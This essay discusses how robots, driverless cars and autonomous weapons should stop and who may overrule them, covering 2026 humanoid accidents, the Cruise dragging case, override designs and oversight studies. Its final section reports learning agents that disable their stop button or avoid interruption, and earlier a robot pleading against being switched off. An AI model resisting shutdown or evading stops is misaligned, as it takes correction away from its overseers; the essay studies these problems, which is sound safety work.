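Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, so their centre of mass is low and they stay upright when the power goes off. Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, but they would rarely need to in a care home with lifts. Legs would need a very good justification on a machine that works beside frail people.

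### What the 2026 accidents show about stopping

Several accidents in 2026 made people worry about humanoids in public. On 21 March, a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi, China, swung its arms as it approached the audience, spun around and hit a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what seems to be the same accident and gives the robot's weight as 35 kg. In June, a robot performing martial arts in Xinjiang kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) cites local press reports that the child was not seriously hurt.

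In September, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*. Handheld controls are vulnerable to such accidents because the person holding one often stands close enough for the robot to hit. In October, Unitree's new H2-X fell during a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou and part of its leg came off.

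None of these reports mentions a serious injury, and makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. In the accidents that hurt children, moving limbs struck them, and the robot in Shaanxi was light. Cutting the power in time might have prevented those injuries, even if the robot had then slumped to the floor. The evidence that a 90 kg machine could crush someone after a stop comes from physics and from falls that hurt nobody, such as one at a trade fair where an earlier Digit dropped its load and landed face down on concrete. This risk should be taken seriously because few heavy humanoids have yet worked among people without barriers, but it is a poor reason to remove the stop button from a small robot.

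### The car that pulled over with a woman underneath

Driverless cars have wheels, so stopping does not tip them over, but where they stop matters. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or the software brings a car to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. A car that stops suddenly in a traffic lane may cause a crash, so designers often have it pull over first.

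On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Two reports describe what happened next. Cruise filed one, a recall report, with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the other for the boards of Cruise and General Motors in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

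1. The taxi braked, but it hit the woman and came to a stop with her partly underneath.
2. Its software misjudged where she was and classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car.
3. After a side impact, the software was supposed to clear the traffic lane, so the taxi started to pull over.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles (12 km) per hour, before it stopped again.

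She survived with severe injuries. Exponent found that one of the cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over was a reasonable rule for the collision that the software had inferred. If another car scrapes a taxi's door, leaving the taxi in the lane exposes its passengers and other drivers to a second crash. San Francisco officials had also complained that year about driverless cars that blocked traffic and fire engines. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the collision that triggers the manoeuvre also makes it more likely that someone is.

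Let q be the chance that a person is under the car, H the harm of dragging them and h the expected harm of staying in the lane. Pulling over does less harm on average only if

q × H < h

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as the expected result of blocking the lane, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is less than one in 1,000. After a collision with an unidentified object, the software had no basis for being that sure, so the car should have stayed where it was until someone had looked underneath.

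Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so the cars would stay still in such cases. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had not driven that far without a person at the wheel, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the flaw before it hurt someone.

### What the rules ask of a stopping car

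The rules on stopping still leave many decisions to the car's software. Germany's road traffic act, which has allowed driverless operation since 2021, requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, switch on its hazard lights and take proper account of the traffic. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state, which a car may leave only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. A check for faults in the car alone would not detect a person beneath it, so makers need to decide in advance which stops require a human check.

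A car can also do harm by failing to stop. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Stopping at the closure would have been much better than going on, since workers could have been on the road ahead.

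Stopping anywhere on a freeway would be a bad general rule, though. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who notices a stationary car three seconds late has already travelled almost 90 metres. A car that is unsure about a cone or a flashing light should therefore slow down early and aim for the shoulder. If a police car is blocking the lane, the car should stop behind it and wait. Cars that wait at junctions can also hold up an ambulance, as Waymo's cars showed during a power cut in San Francisco.

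### Harm by doing and harm by allowing

In these cases, stopping at the wrong moment or in the wrong place creates a new danger. Sometimes stopping only leaves an existing danger in place. If the care robot stops beside Mrs Hill while she lies on the floor, she may spend the night there with a broken hip.

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot supported this view with two rescue cases. In the first, a rescuer who can reach either one drowning person or a group of five may save the five and let the one drown. In the second, a rescuer driving to save five people may not run over someone trapped on the road to get there in time. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the moral difference seems to lie in how the one person dies.

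The view that doing harm is worse than allowing it supports halting by default when a robot is in doubt. A robot that acts on a mistaken judgement may injure someone who would otherwise have been fine, whereas one that halts leaves people to whatever would have happened anyway.

James Rachels rejected the premise that killing is worse than letting die. In his 1975 example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another goes in with the same plan, finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels argued that the second man behaved no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction can reply that both men are so wicked that the example hides any difference between their acts. That reply doesn't undermine the point about care robots, because watching a child drown looks much worse in someone whose job is to look after him, and a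 care robot is in the home to look after Mrs Hill. Asimov's First Law already forbade a robot to let people come to harm by failing to act.

People who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm must still decide which of the two a halt is. A useful test is to compare how the person fares after the halt with how she would have fared if the robot had never been there. If the robot halts before lifting Mrs Hill from her bed, she is still in bed and no worse off. If it lifts her, then halts and lets her slip, she falls from a height to which the robot raised her. In that case the robot has done harm, even though its last action was to switch off.

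The robot created the danger of a fall by lifting the patient. This makes it different from the boy in the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on withdrawing aid, who plugs a leak in a dyke with his finger and eventually walks away. The boy seems to let the town flood, since he was only holding back a danger that already existed. Someone might object that the robot likewise only stops holding the patient up, but the comparison would be closer if it had caught her as she was falling from a window.

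By the same test, freezing beside Mrs Hill on the floor looks like allowing harm, because she would have been lying there even if the home had no robot. This changes if people have come to rely on the robot. If the home cancelled its night rounds when it bought the robot, or if Mrs Hill put away her alarm pendant, a nurse would have found her sooner had there been no robot. The robot's presence has then made her worse off, so its owners cannot excuse the halt as merely leaving things as they were.

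The distinction also has to have some weight. Suppose Mrs Hill is sliding out of her chair. Catching her carries a 5 percent chance of breaking her wrist, and halting carries a 40 percent chance that she breaks it in the fall. If harm by doing counts k times as much as harm by allowing, halting is right only if

k × 5 > 40

so k must be more than 8. Someone could hold so strong a view, but the case for halting would then depend on that number, and Mrs Hill might reasonably prefer a smaller one.

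The practical arguments for halting by default are stronger. People can approach a stationary machine, understand what it is doing and take over. A halt is usually reversible, and it keeps a robot that can't interpret its situation from creating unforeseen dangers. These advantages are large when the robot is carrying laundry. They mostly disappear when nobody is nearby to take over, or when the harm grows while the robot waits. People who program a robot to freeze in those cases have chosen the result, since they can predict it when they write the rule.

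### Choosing a response by task and phase

Designers can give a robot several responses to use instead of a single halt: slow down, hold still, retreat, finish the critical step, or power off. The right one depends on the task and how far along the robot is. Companies should settle these responses before the robot starts work. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues this for industrial robots, which need approved "exit states" for when they lose permission to continue.

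Suppose a two-armed robot on a wheeled base is moving Mrs Hill from her bed to a wheelchair. The base is statically stable, so only she can fall. The table lists what the robot might do if she says "stop" or if one of its arm motors develops a fault.

| Phase | If she says "stop" | If an arm motor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the bed | Hold still, then back away. | Power off. |
| Sliding its arms under her | Hold still, then slowly withdraw them. | Power off and call a nurse to free her. |
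| Raising her above the mattress | Lower her onto the bed. | Lower her onto the bed with the other motors. |
| Moving her to the chair | Slow down and lower her onto the nearer of bed and chair. | Lock the arms, roll slowly to the nearer surface and call a nurse. |
| Lowering her into the chair | Finish lowering her, more slowly. | Lock the arms and call a nurse. |
| Withdrawing its arms | Hold still until she is comfortable, then withdraw. | Power off and call a nurse. |

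When a robot that lifts patients has a fault, powering off is a good response if the bed or chair is supporting the patient's weight. If the robot is supporting her, powering off is safe only if brakes hold its arms in place. Even then, she can't stay there for long with two metal arms pressing into her back and thighs, so the robot should hold still for a limited time, perhaps 30 seconds, and then lower her if it can. It also needs a mechanical release, like those on many hospital hoists, so that a nurse can lower her without power if the robot can't.

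Halfway between the bed and the chair, the robot also has to stick to its choice of surface, or it could waver between the two, as Winfield's robot did between two proxies.

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override every other function, so the lowering movement has to be part of the stop rather than a separate function that blocks it. The standard's category for controlled stops allows this. The safety controller has to run the movement even if the main computer has crashed. A nurse can then press the red button without wondering whether Mrs Hill will fall. But the robot will not freeze at once, so the home should tell its staff that the arms will keep moving after the button is pressed. Otherwise a nurse may think the button is broken and try to pull Mrs Hill free.

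### What a clever stop depends on

A stop with several possible responses needs information that a plain stop does not. The lifting robot has to determine whether Mrs Hill's weight is on the bed or on its arms, and an error could make it power off at the wrong moment. The Cruise taxi also had a choice of responses. It was able to brake and steer, but its software chose the response meant for a different type of collision.

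If the robot makes ten lifts a day and someone stops one lift in 50, it will be stopped 73 times a year. If it identifies the phase correctly 99 percent of the time, it will respond to the wrong phase about once every 16 months. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as lowering its empty arms when it should have backed away. Across 100 robots, though, there would be about 73 errors a year, and in some of them the robot would drop a patient.

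Designers can reduce this dependence by using simple sensors. A load cell in each arm measures weight directly, so the robot need not infer from camera images whether it is carrying someone. Designers can also choose the response that does the least harm if the information is wrong, which depends on the machine. When the lifting robot's sensors disagree, it should slowly lower its arms, which prevents a fall if it is carrying someone and otherwise wastes a few seconds. For a car that has just hit something unknown, the safer choice is to stay still.

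The most robust answer is level 4 on the IEEE scale, where the robot works so that even a crude stop would be acceptable at any moment. Staff could park the wheelchair against the bed, at the same height, and the robot could carry Mrs Hill across just above the mattress and the seat. If everything failed at once, she would drop five centimetres onto something soft.

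## Who should have the last word, and do people use it well?

If the robot carries Mrs Hill just above the mattress, anyone can safely stop it halfway, but letting anyone force a lift that the robot has refused could still be dangerous. Designers who want people to have the last word therefore need one rule for who may stop a robot and another for who may make it go ahead. They also need to know how people use these powers, because a supervisor who hesitates or trusts the robot too readily offers little protection.

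### One person to stop, two to fire

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), propose both rules for an armed robot whose ethical governor blocks attacks that would break the laws of war or the mission's own rules. An operator who disagrees with an attack can use the console to withdraw the robot's permission to fire, without needing anyone else's agreement or having to read anything first. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop.

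They make it deliberately slow to force the robot to fire:

1. The operator sees each prohibition that the attack would break, with the reasons for it and any expert opinion on similar cases.
2. The operator ticks off each prohibition separately to confirm that they understand it.
3. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, each send a coded message. The messages must arrive in the right order, and neither may come from the robot.
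4. The system notifies higher authorities, who review the decision afterwards.

Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the stop was like a "big red button". He hoped that notifying military lawyers of every forced attack would discourage illegal ones.

The argument for allowing forced attacks comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people may override the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and that whoever does so must bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to follow the laws in every case and people to make any decision to override them. When people force the robot to fire, the researchers treat it as an extension of the soldier, and the operators take full responsibility.

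Even so, they suggest that designers might be wise to omit the override to fire. Without it, the robot could err only by holding its fire. Omitting it seems right, because an army facing a real catastrophe would have other weapons that its officers could fire themselves.

### How a stop could become an order to fire

The design uses a single override signal for both purposes. It combines the signal with the governor's decision by "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

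weapon can fire = governor permits XOR operator overrides

| Governor's setting | Override | Result | What the operator has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | Accepted the refusal |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Forced the weapon past the governor |
| Fire | No | Can fire | Let the attack go ahead |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | Stopped the attack |

The override therefore reverses the governor's decision. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack on a convoy, and the operator sees a school bus pull in among the trucks and presses the override. In the same half second, the governor's software detects the bus and withdraws permission. The inputs now match the second row, so the override that the operator meant as a stop gives permission to fire.

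A stop that stays on until someone resets it, as on a factory machine, would be worse. The weapon could then fire only when the governor forbade it. An operator who stopped the attack on the convoy and left the override on would leave the drone able to attack the funeral in the cemetery. And if each press reversed the one before, an anxious operator who pressed twice would cancel the stop.

The two-key rule prevents the badly timed stop only if the software applies it to the governor's setting at the moment of firing. A single press would then lack the second authorisation and have no effect. But the software might instead check the authorisation when the operator presses the button, while the governor still permits the attack and one person's authority is enough. If it then combined the accepted press with the governor's new setting, the weapon could fire.

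Arkin and colleagues do not discuss a stop that arrives while the governor's setting is changing. They may have meant the table mainly as a summary of outcomes, since the operator's steps for stopping an attack are quite different from those for forcing one, but a programmer who followed the table literally would build in the fault.

A dedicated stop, which can only remove permission, avoids the problem:

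weapon can fire = (governor permits OR two people authorise) AND NOT stop

Pressing this stop early, late or twice has the same result. The operator doesn't need to know the governor's output. If designers omit the override to fire, they can drop the part about two people and the stop still works.

A dedicated stop cannot recall a missile the drone has already fired. An enemy who learned to imitate the stop signal could also disarm the weapon, so the drone would have to check who sent it without slowing the operator down.

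### Which refusals a user may overrule

Most robots are unarmed, and they have many more reasons to refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues list which refusals a user should be able to overrule.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
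| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

Some entries are easy to accept, such as a robot being unable to prepare a sandwich when there is no food in the house. A cleaning robot might sensibly leave a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor later, but a person should be able to override it if someone is about to slip. A taxi might refuse to go off-road to avoid damaging itself, but a passenger who urgently needs a hospital should be able to overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues add that someone has to decide who has the right to let the machine be damaged.

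The entry for unethical orders is much harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines, even autonomous ones, as tools that extend people's will. On that view, a user who understands that an order will break a norm and accepts liability should be able to insist on it. They also want the user to contest the robot's reasons in a structured dialogue, but they do not require this when the robot refuses for safety or efficiency.

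According to the table, a user who accepts liability can make the assistant send phishing emails it has refused to send. But the recipients have not agreed to the risk, which is the reason Slavkovik and colleagues give for protecting bystanders. If that reason justifies protecting bystanders from physical injury, it should also justify protecting the recipients from financial loss.

Liability does little to close the gap. If the sender uses the emails to take £200 from each of 5,000 people, he or she owes £1 million, but the victims will recover it only if someone finds the sender and the money is still there.

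One argument for letting people overrule a robot's moral refusals is that its moral rules can be wrong or too crude. A robot might refuse to photograph a confidential file when a nurse needs the picture to report abuse. If nobody could overrule it, the people who wrote the rule would have the last word in a situation they had never seen.

A better test is whether forcing the act would put someone who has not agreed to it at risk of serious harm, physical or otherwise. That would rule out the phishing emails but still let a competent adult insist on a fourth glass of wine. The test needs a risk threshold, because the woman whose breathalyser stops her from fleeing a violent partner would put other road users at some risk by driving. Under the table's absolute "no", she could not drive away even if the road were empty and her life were in danger.

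The robot also has to decide which row applies, and an act can fall under several. Handing a knife to a man who is threatening his wife is both unethical, which the user may overrule, and unsafe for another person, which the user may not. Applying the strictest row would protect her, but it would also prevent a passenger from overruling a taxi whose camera mistook a shadow for a pedestrian. Arkin and colleagues' second key could help here by letting the passenger overrule the taxi if a remote supervisor looked at the camera image and agreed.

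The two schemes conflict over armed robots. Slavkovik and colleagues' table would let nobody force a drone to attack a funeral, because the attack would endanger people who have not consented. Arkin and colleagues' override would let two officers force the attack, though their advice to consider omitting that override brings their position close to Slavkovik and colleagues'.

### The American rule on switching weapons off

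The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to give trained operators clear procedures for turning those functions on and off. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive sets no time limit for a stop to take effect and has no equivalent of the two-key rule for forcing an attack.

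How much control an operator has during an attack depends on the type of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator chooses the target or a specific group of targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, but its operators can intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive also allows autonomous weapons without such supervision, though senior officials must usually approve them before development and again before use. Every such weapon must have a way to be deactivated, but the directive doesn't require that operators have a chance to stop each attack.

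Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories. The confusion matters because "a human supervises it" could mean that a person chose the target or only that a person could have stopped the attack.

The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

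The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Deactivation procedures are still required after a waiver, but one purpose of the reviews is to check that those procedures exist.

The rule may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns in a letter about a rapid revision and asked how the department would manage the risks if it curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. In early December 2026, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

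Congress may write its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the association says has lacked a clear definition.

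A revision to American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes people as starting the actions now. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

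The change would make the stop much more important. When a person has to start an attack, an operator who is distracted or unsure prevents it by doing nothing. When software starts it and a person monitors, doing nothing lets the attack go ahead, so the rule depends on how reliably people step in.

### Hesitating at the switch

In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting Persons From Turning Off the Robot?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people each work with a Nao humanoid robot and then offered them the chance to switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was scared. Of those 43, 13 left it running, and the other 30 took roughly twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot did not object.

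People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike before its emotional plea, possibly because the plea clashed with its earlier manner. A robot's character can also affect hesitation without a plea. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found that people hesitated almost three times as long before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot as an unintelligent, disagreeable one.

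Horstmann and colleagues' experiment is a good reason to forbid makers from having robots plead against being stopped. Today's robots can converse far more naturally than a 2018 Nao, so their pleas might well be harder to ignore. However, nobody in the experiment was in danger and participants were free to leave the robot on, so the result does not mean that three people in ten would let a robot crush a colleague.

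A robot can have a legitimate reason to warn about stopping, for example if it is holding a patient. It should give that warning while stopping, rather than delaying the stop to argue.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Some people do not use the stop because they assume the robot is right. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. Half of them saw it guide them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 went where the robot pointed, towards an exit they had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

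Only about 13 of the participants had seen the robot fail, so the fact that they all followed it is weak evidence that nearly everyone would. If 80 percent of people would follow such a robot, all 13 would do so about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The result shows that most people in that setting would follow the robot, but as many as a fifth might not.

People had some reason to follow the robot, since it looked like official emergency equipment and pointed to a plausible exit. In smaller follow-up trials, however, it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

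Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues found a similar effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a drone simulation judged whether a target was an enemy, and then a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. The robot's advice contained no information, so they had no good reason to defer to it, though nobody's life was at stake.

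Alan Wagner helped design the two-key override and worked on both overtrust experiments. Together, the override and the experiments suggest that the greater danger is an attack that the governor wrongly permits. An operator who trusts the machine too much will rarely force it past a refusal but may fail to stop it when it picks the wrong target, an error the two-key rule does not address.

### When a question weakens a norm

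How a robot asks a question can also influence the person who has the last word. Jackson and Williams found evidence that a clarifying question can weaken a norm, in work including *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019).

They traced the problem to the sequence of steps in many dialogue systems, which work out what a command refers to before judging whether it is moral. If someone tells the robot to take "the wallet" and there are two, it asks which one. Because it asks before running the moral check, a robot that would have refused the theft seems willing to commit it.

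Jackson and Williams then measured how people judged improper acts shortly after a robot had asked a clarifying question of this kind. People saw the acts as more permissible in that context and misjudged the robot's willingness to carry them out. The experiments did not measure whether anyone later behaved worse.

A robot should check whether each possible meaning of a command is ethical before asking which one the person meant. If taking either wallet would be theft, the robot should refuse without asking which one. If only one wallet belongs to the person asking, the robot can ask, but it should explain why ownership matters. The robot should also make this check before it refers a decision to a person, because a nurse who reads "Should I give Mrs Hill the second dose now or at nine?" may choose a time without asking whether Mrs Hill should have a second dose at all.

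### How long it takes to take over

Even a person who is willing to step in needs time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers use a motorway simulator that occasionally asked them to resume control, with no emergency or deadline. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to do so when watching the road and 6.1 seconds when reading a magazine. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

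At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26, so the average time drivers need to take control is a poor guide for designers. If a car allows six seconds, about half of the drivers who are reading will not have taken control when the time runs out.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and slower when they were using a handheld device. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also quicker, which suggests that practice helps.

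These times measure how soon a driver takes hold of the controls, not how soon the driver understands what is happening. Someone monitoring an armed drone has to notice that the target is a school bus, possibly after hours of looking at correct targets, and then press a button quickly.

### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in this position often take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, because the nearest operator takes the blame.

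One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

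The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the same pattern. An Uber test car hit her while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

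The driver shared the blame, since watching the road was the job. But Uber had designed a system in which one bored person was the last protection against a known kind of failure. Elish's concept is useful for examining that design without excusing the driver.

Arkin and colleagues' responsibility adviser, the software that manages the overrides, could also create a moral crumple zone. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a name, a military number and a training date, then reads the mission's obligations one by one, along with any prohibitions that have changed since training. The operator types their name to accept responsibility. This is meant to make clear who is responsible for what, but the operator did not write the rules or the software that identifies targets, and cannot test either from the console.

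The team tried the adviser on two missions, with an experimenter playing an untrained user, and it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test could not show whether a tired operator would read them or tick through them without reading.

The night nurse could be in the same position if the robot left something important out of its message, so the home should record the message as well as the nurse's decision.

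### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. Yet he also found that the policies make flawed software look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseer.

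Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency asks of them, before putting it into use. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Directive 3000.09 partly meets this standard. Before approving a weapon for use, officials must verify that its interfaces and training have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgement. But the department judges its own evidence, and the public does not review it.

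A rule also needs staff to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The survey covered officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it. The office that helps train staff on the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that Green's concern applies to weapons too.

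Green's criticism applies differently to stopping a robot and to forcing it to act. Suppose a robot is right 95 percent of the time, and its supervisor corrects half of its mistakes but also overrules 4 percent of its correct decisions. A wrongful act does 50 units of harm, and a needless halt or refusal does 1.

| | Stopping: 1,000 acts | Forcing: 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes put right | 25 | 25 |
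| Correct decisions overruled | 38 | 38 |
| Harm prevented | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| Harm caused | 38 × 1 = 38 | 38 × 50 = 1,900 |

A supervisor who does much good with a stop button does great harm when given the power to force the robot to act. This supports Arkin and colleagues' asymmetry even for people with mediocre judgement.

If two such supervisors had to agree, and judged independently, they would override only 1 or 2 of the 950 correct refusals instead of 38, and the harm they caused would fall from 1,900 to 76. However, an operator's immediate superior may not be independent, especially if both see the same screen or the superior gave the original order. A supervisor elsewhere who looked at the evidence before hearing the operator's opinion would be a better choice.

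These figures are based on the assumption that refusing does little harm. But a mistaken refusal to call an ambulance could be as bad as a wrongful act, and two supervisors with the power to force the call would then prevent far more harm than they caused. The simplest solution in that case, though, is to give Mrs Hill and the nurse a telephone that does not depend on the robot.

### Making the last word work

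Defenders of human oversight reply that organisations can prepare overseers much better than they usually do. Airline pilots can practise stalls in a simulator, and the finding that drivers take over faster when they have done it before suggests that even brief practice has some effect. Robot operators need to practise disagreeing with the machine as well as working its controls, because a nurse, for example, who receives only correct advice from a robot in training will learn to accept its advice.

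Drills could provide this and measure the result. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons among the X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and reveals how many they miss. Once a month, a care home could have its robot offer a nurse the wrong resident's tablets, using dummy pills, and count how often the nurse objects. If nurses caught only half the mistakes, the home would know not to rely on them as the last safeguard. This is the kind of evidence Green wants organisations to have before they start.

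Staff should also press the real stop button in drills. People who have done this several times will know how the robot moves as it stops, and may be less likely to hesitate to stop a robot they like.

Time limits are harder to get right. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law that would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that they do not approve it without thinking. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems.

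A five-second delay would prevent a weapon from firing before anyone could react. But some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took longer than that just to resume steering, so five seconds is very little time to judge whether a target is lawful. The weapon should also not fire if nobody responds in time, so that an operator's distraction leads only to a missed target.

Making clear who can overrule the robot would help with delays that training cannot remove. A nurse who is unsure whether they are allowed to do so may spend the available time looking for a manager. The home should decide who has this authority before the robot arrives. Anyone, including a visitor, could stop the robot's movements. Mrs Hill could insist on a lift that endangers only her, if she is competent to decide. Making the robot do something that might harm another resident would require approval from both the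 nurse and a manager, after each had assessed the situation separately. The home would also have to name a deputy for nights when the manager does not answer.

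## Will a robot that learns leave its stop alone?

A care home can decide that anyone may stop its robot, but a robot that learns from experience may become harder to stop. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train robots, software tries different acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the acts that bring the most reward. A robot receives no reward for its task while it is stopped, so acts that make a stop less likely can increase its total reward. It can therefore learn to avoid being stopped even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself.

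Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated warehouse robot. It gains 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one for every step. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor, where half the time a stop freezes the robot so that it won't run into workers. A frozen robot keeps losing a point per step until the run ends at 100 steps. The robot can also take a detour past a button that disables the stop. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route scores 42 if nothing stops the robot, and the detour scores 38. A frozen run scores −100, so the direct route averages

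0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

The detour clearly earns a higher score, and would still do so if the stop froze the robot in only 3 runs out of 100. Of the two learning programs tested, A2C learned to disable the stop and Rainbow did not.

A robot that loses points for every minute it works may instead learn to get people to stop it. A learning system is interruptible if it learns neither to avoid stops nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that fitting a kill switch is easy, but training a system that doesn't learn to avoid it is hard.

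### The robot that stayed indoors

A robot can learn to avoid being stopped without touching its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a worker shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. It rains half the time, so outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. Unless the robot can check the weather first, it learns to stay inside even on dry days.

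Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They first implement the stop as a change in the robot's own behaviour. The stop signal might make the robot walk back inside under a fixed program, instead of a worker carrying it in. The robot then records that it walked inside, not that carrying a box earned nothing.

The robot also needs a suitable learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate how much future reward each act will bring, and correct the estimate after every step. They differ in what they move the estimate towards:

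Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next act

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next act actually taken

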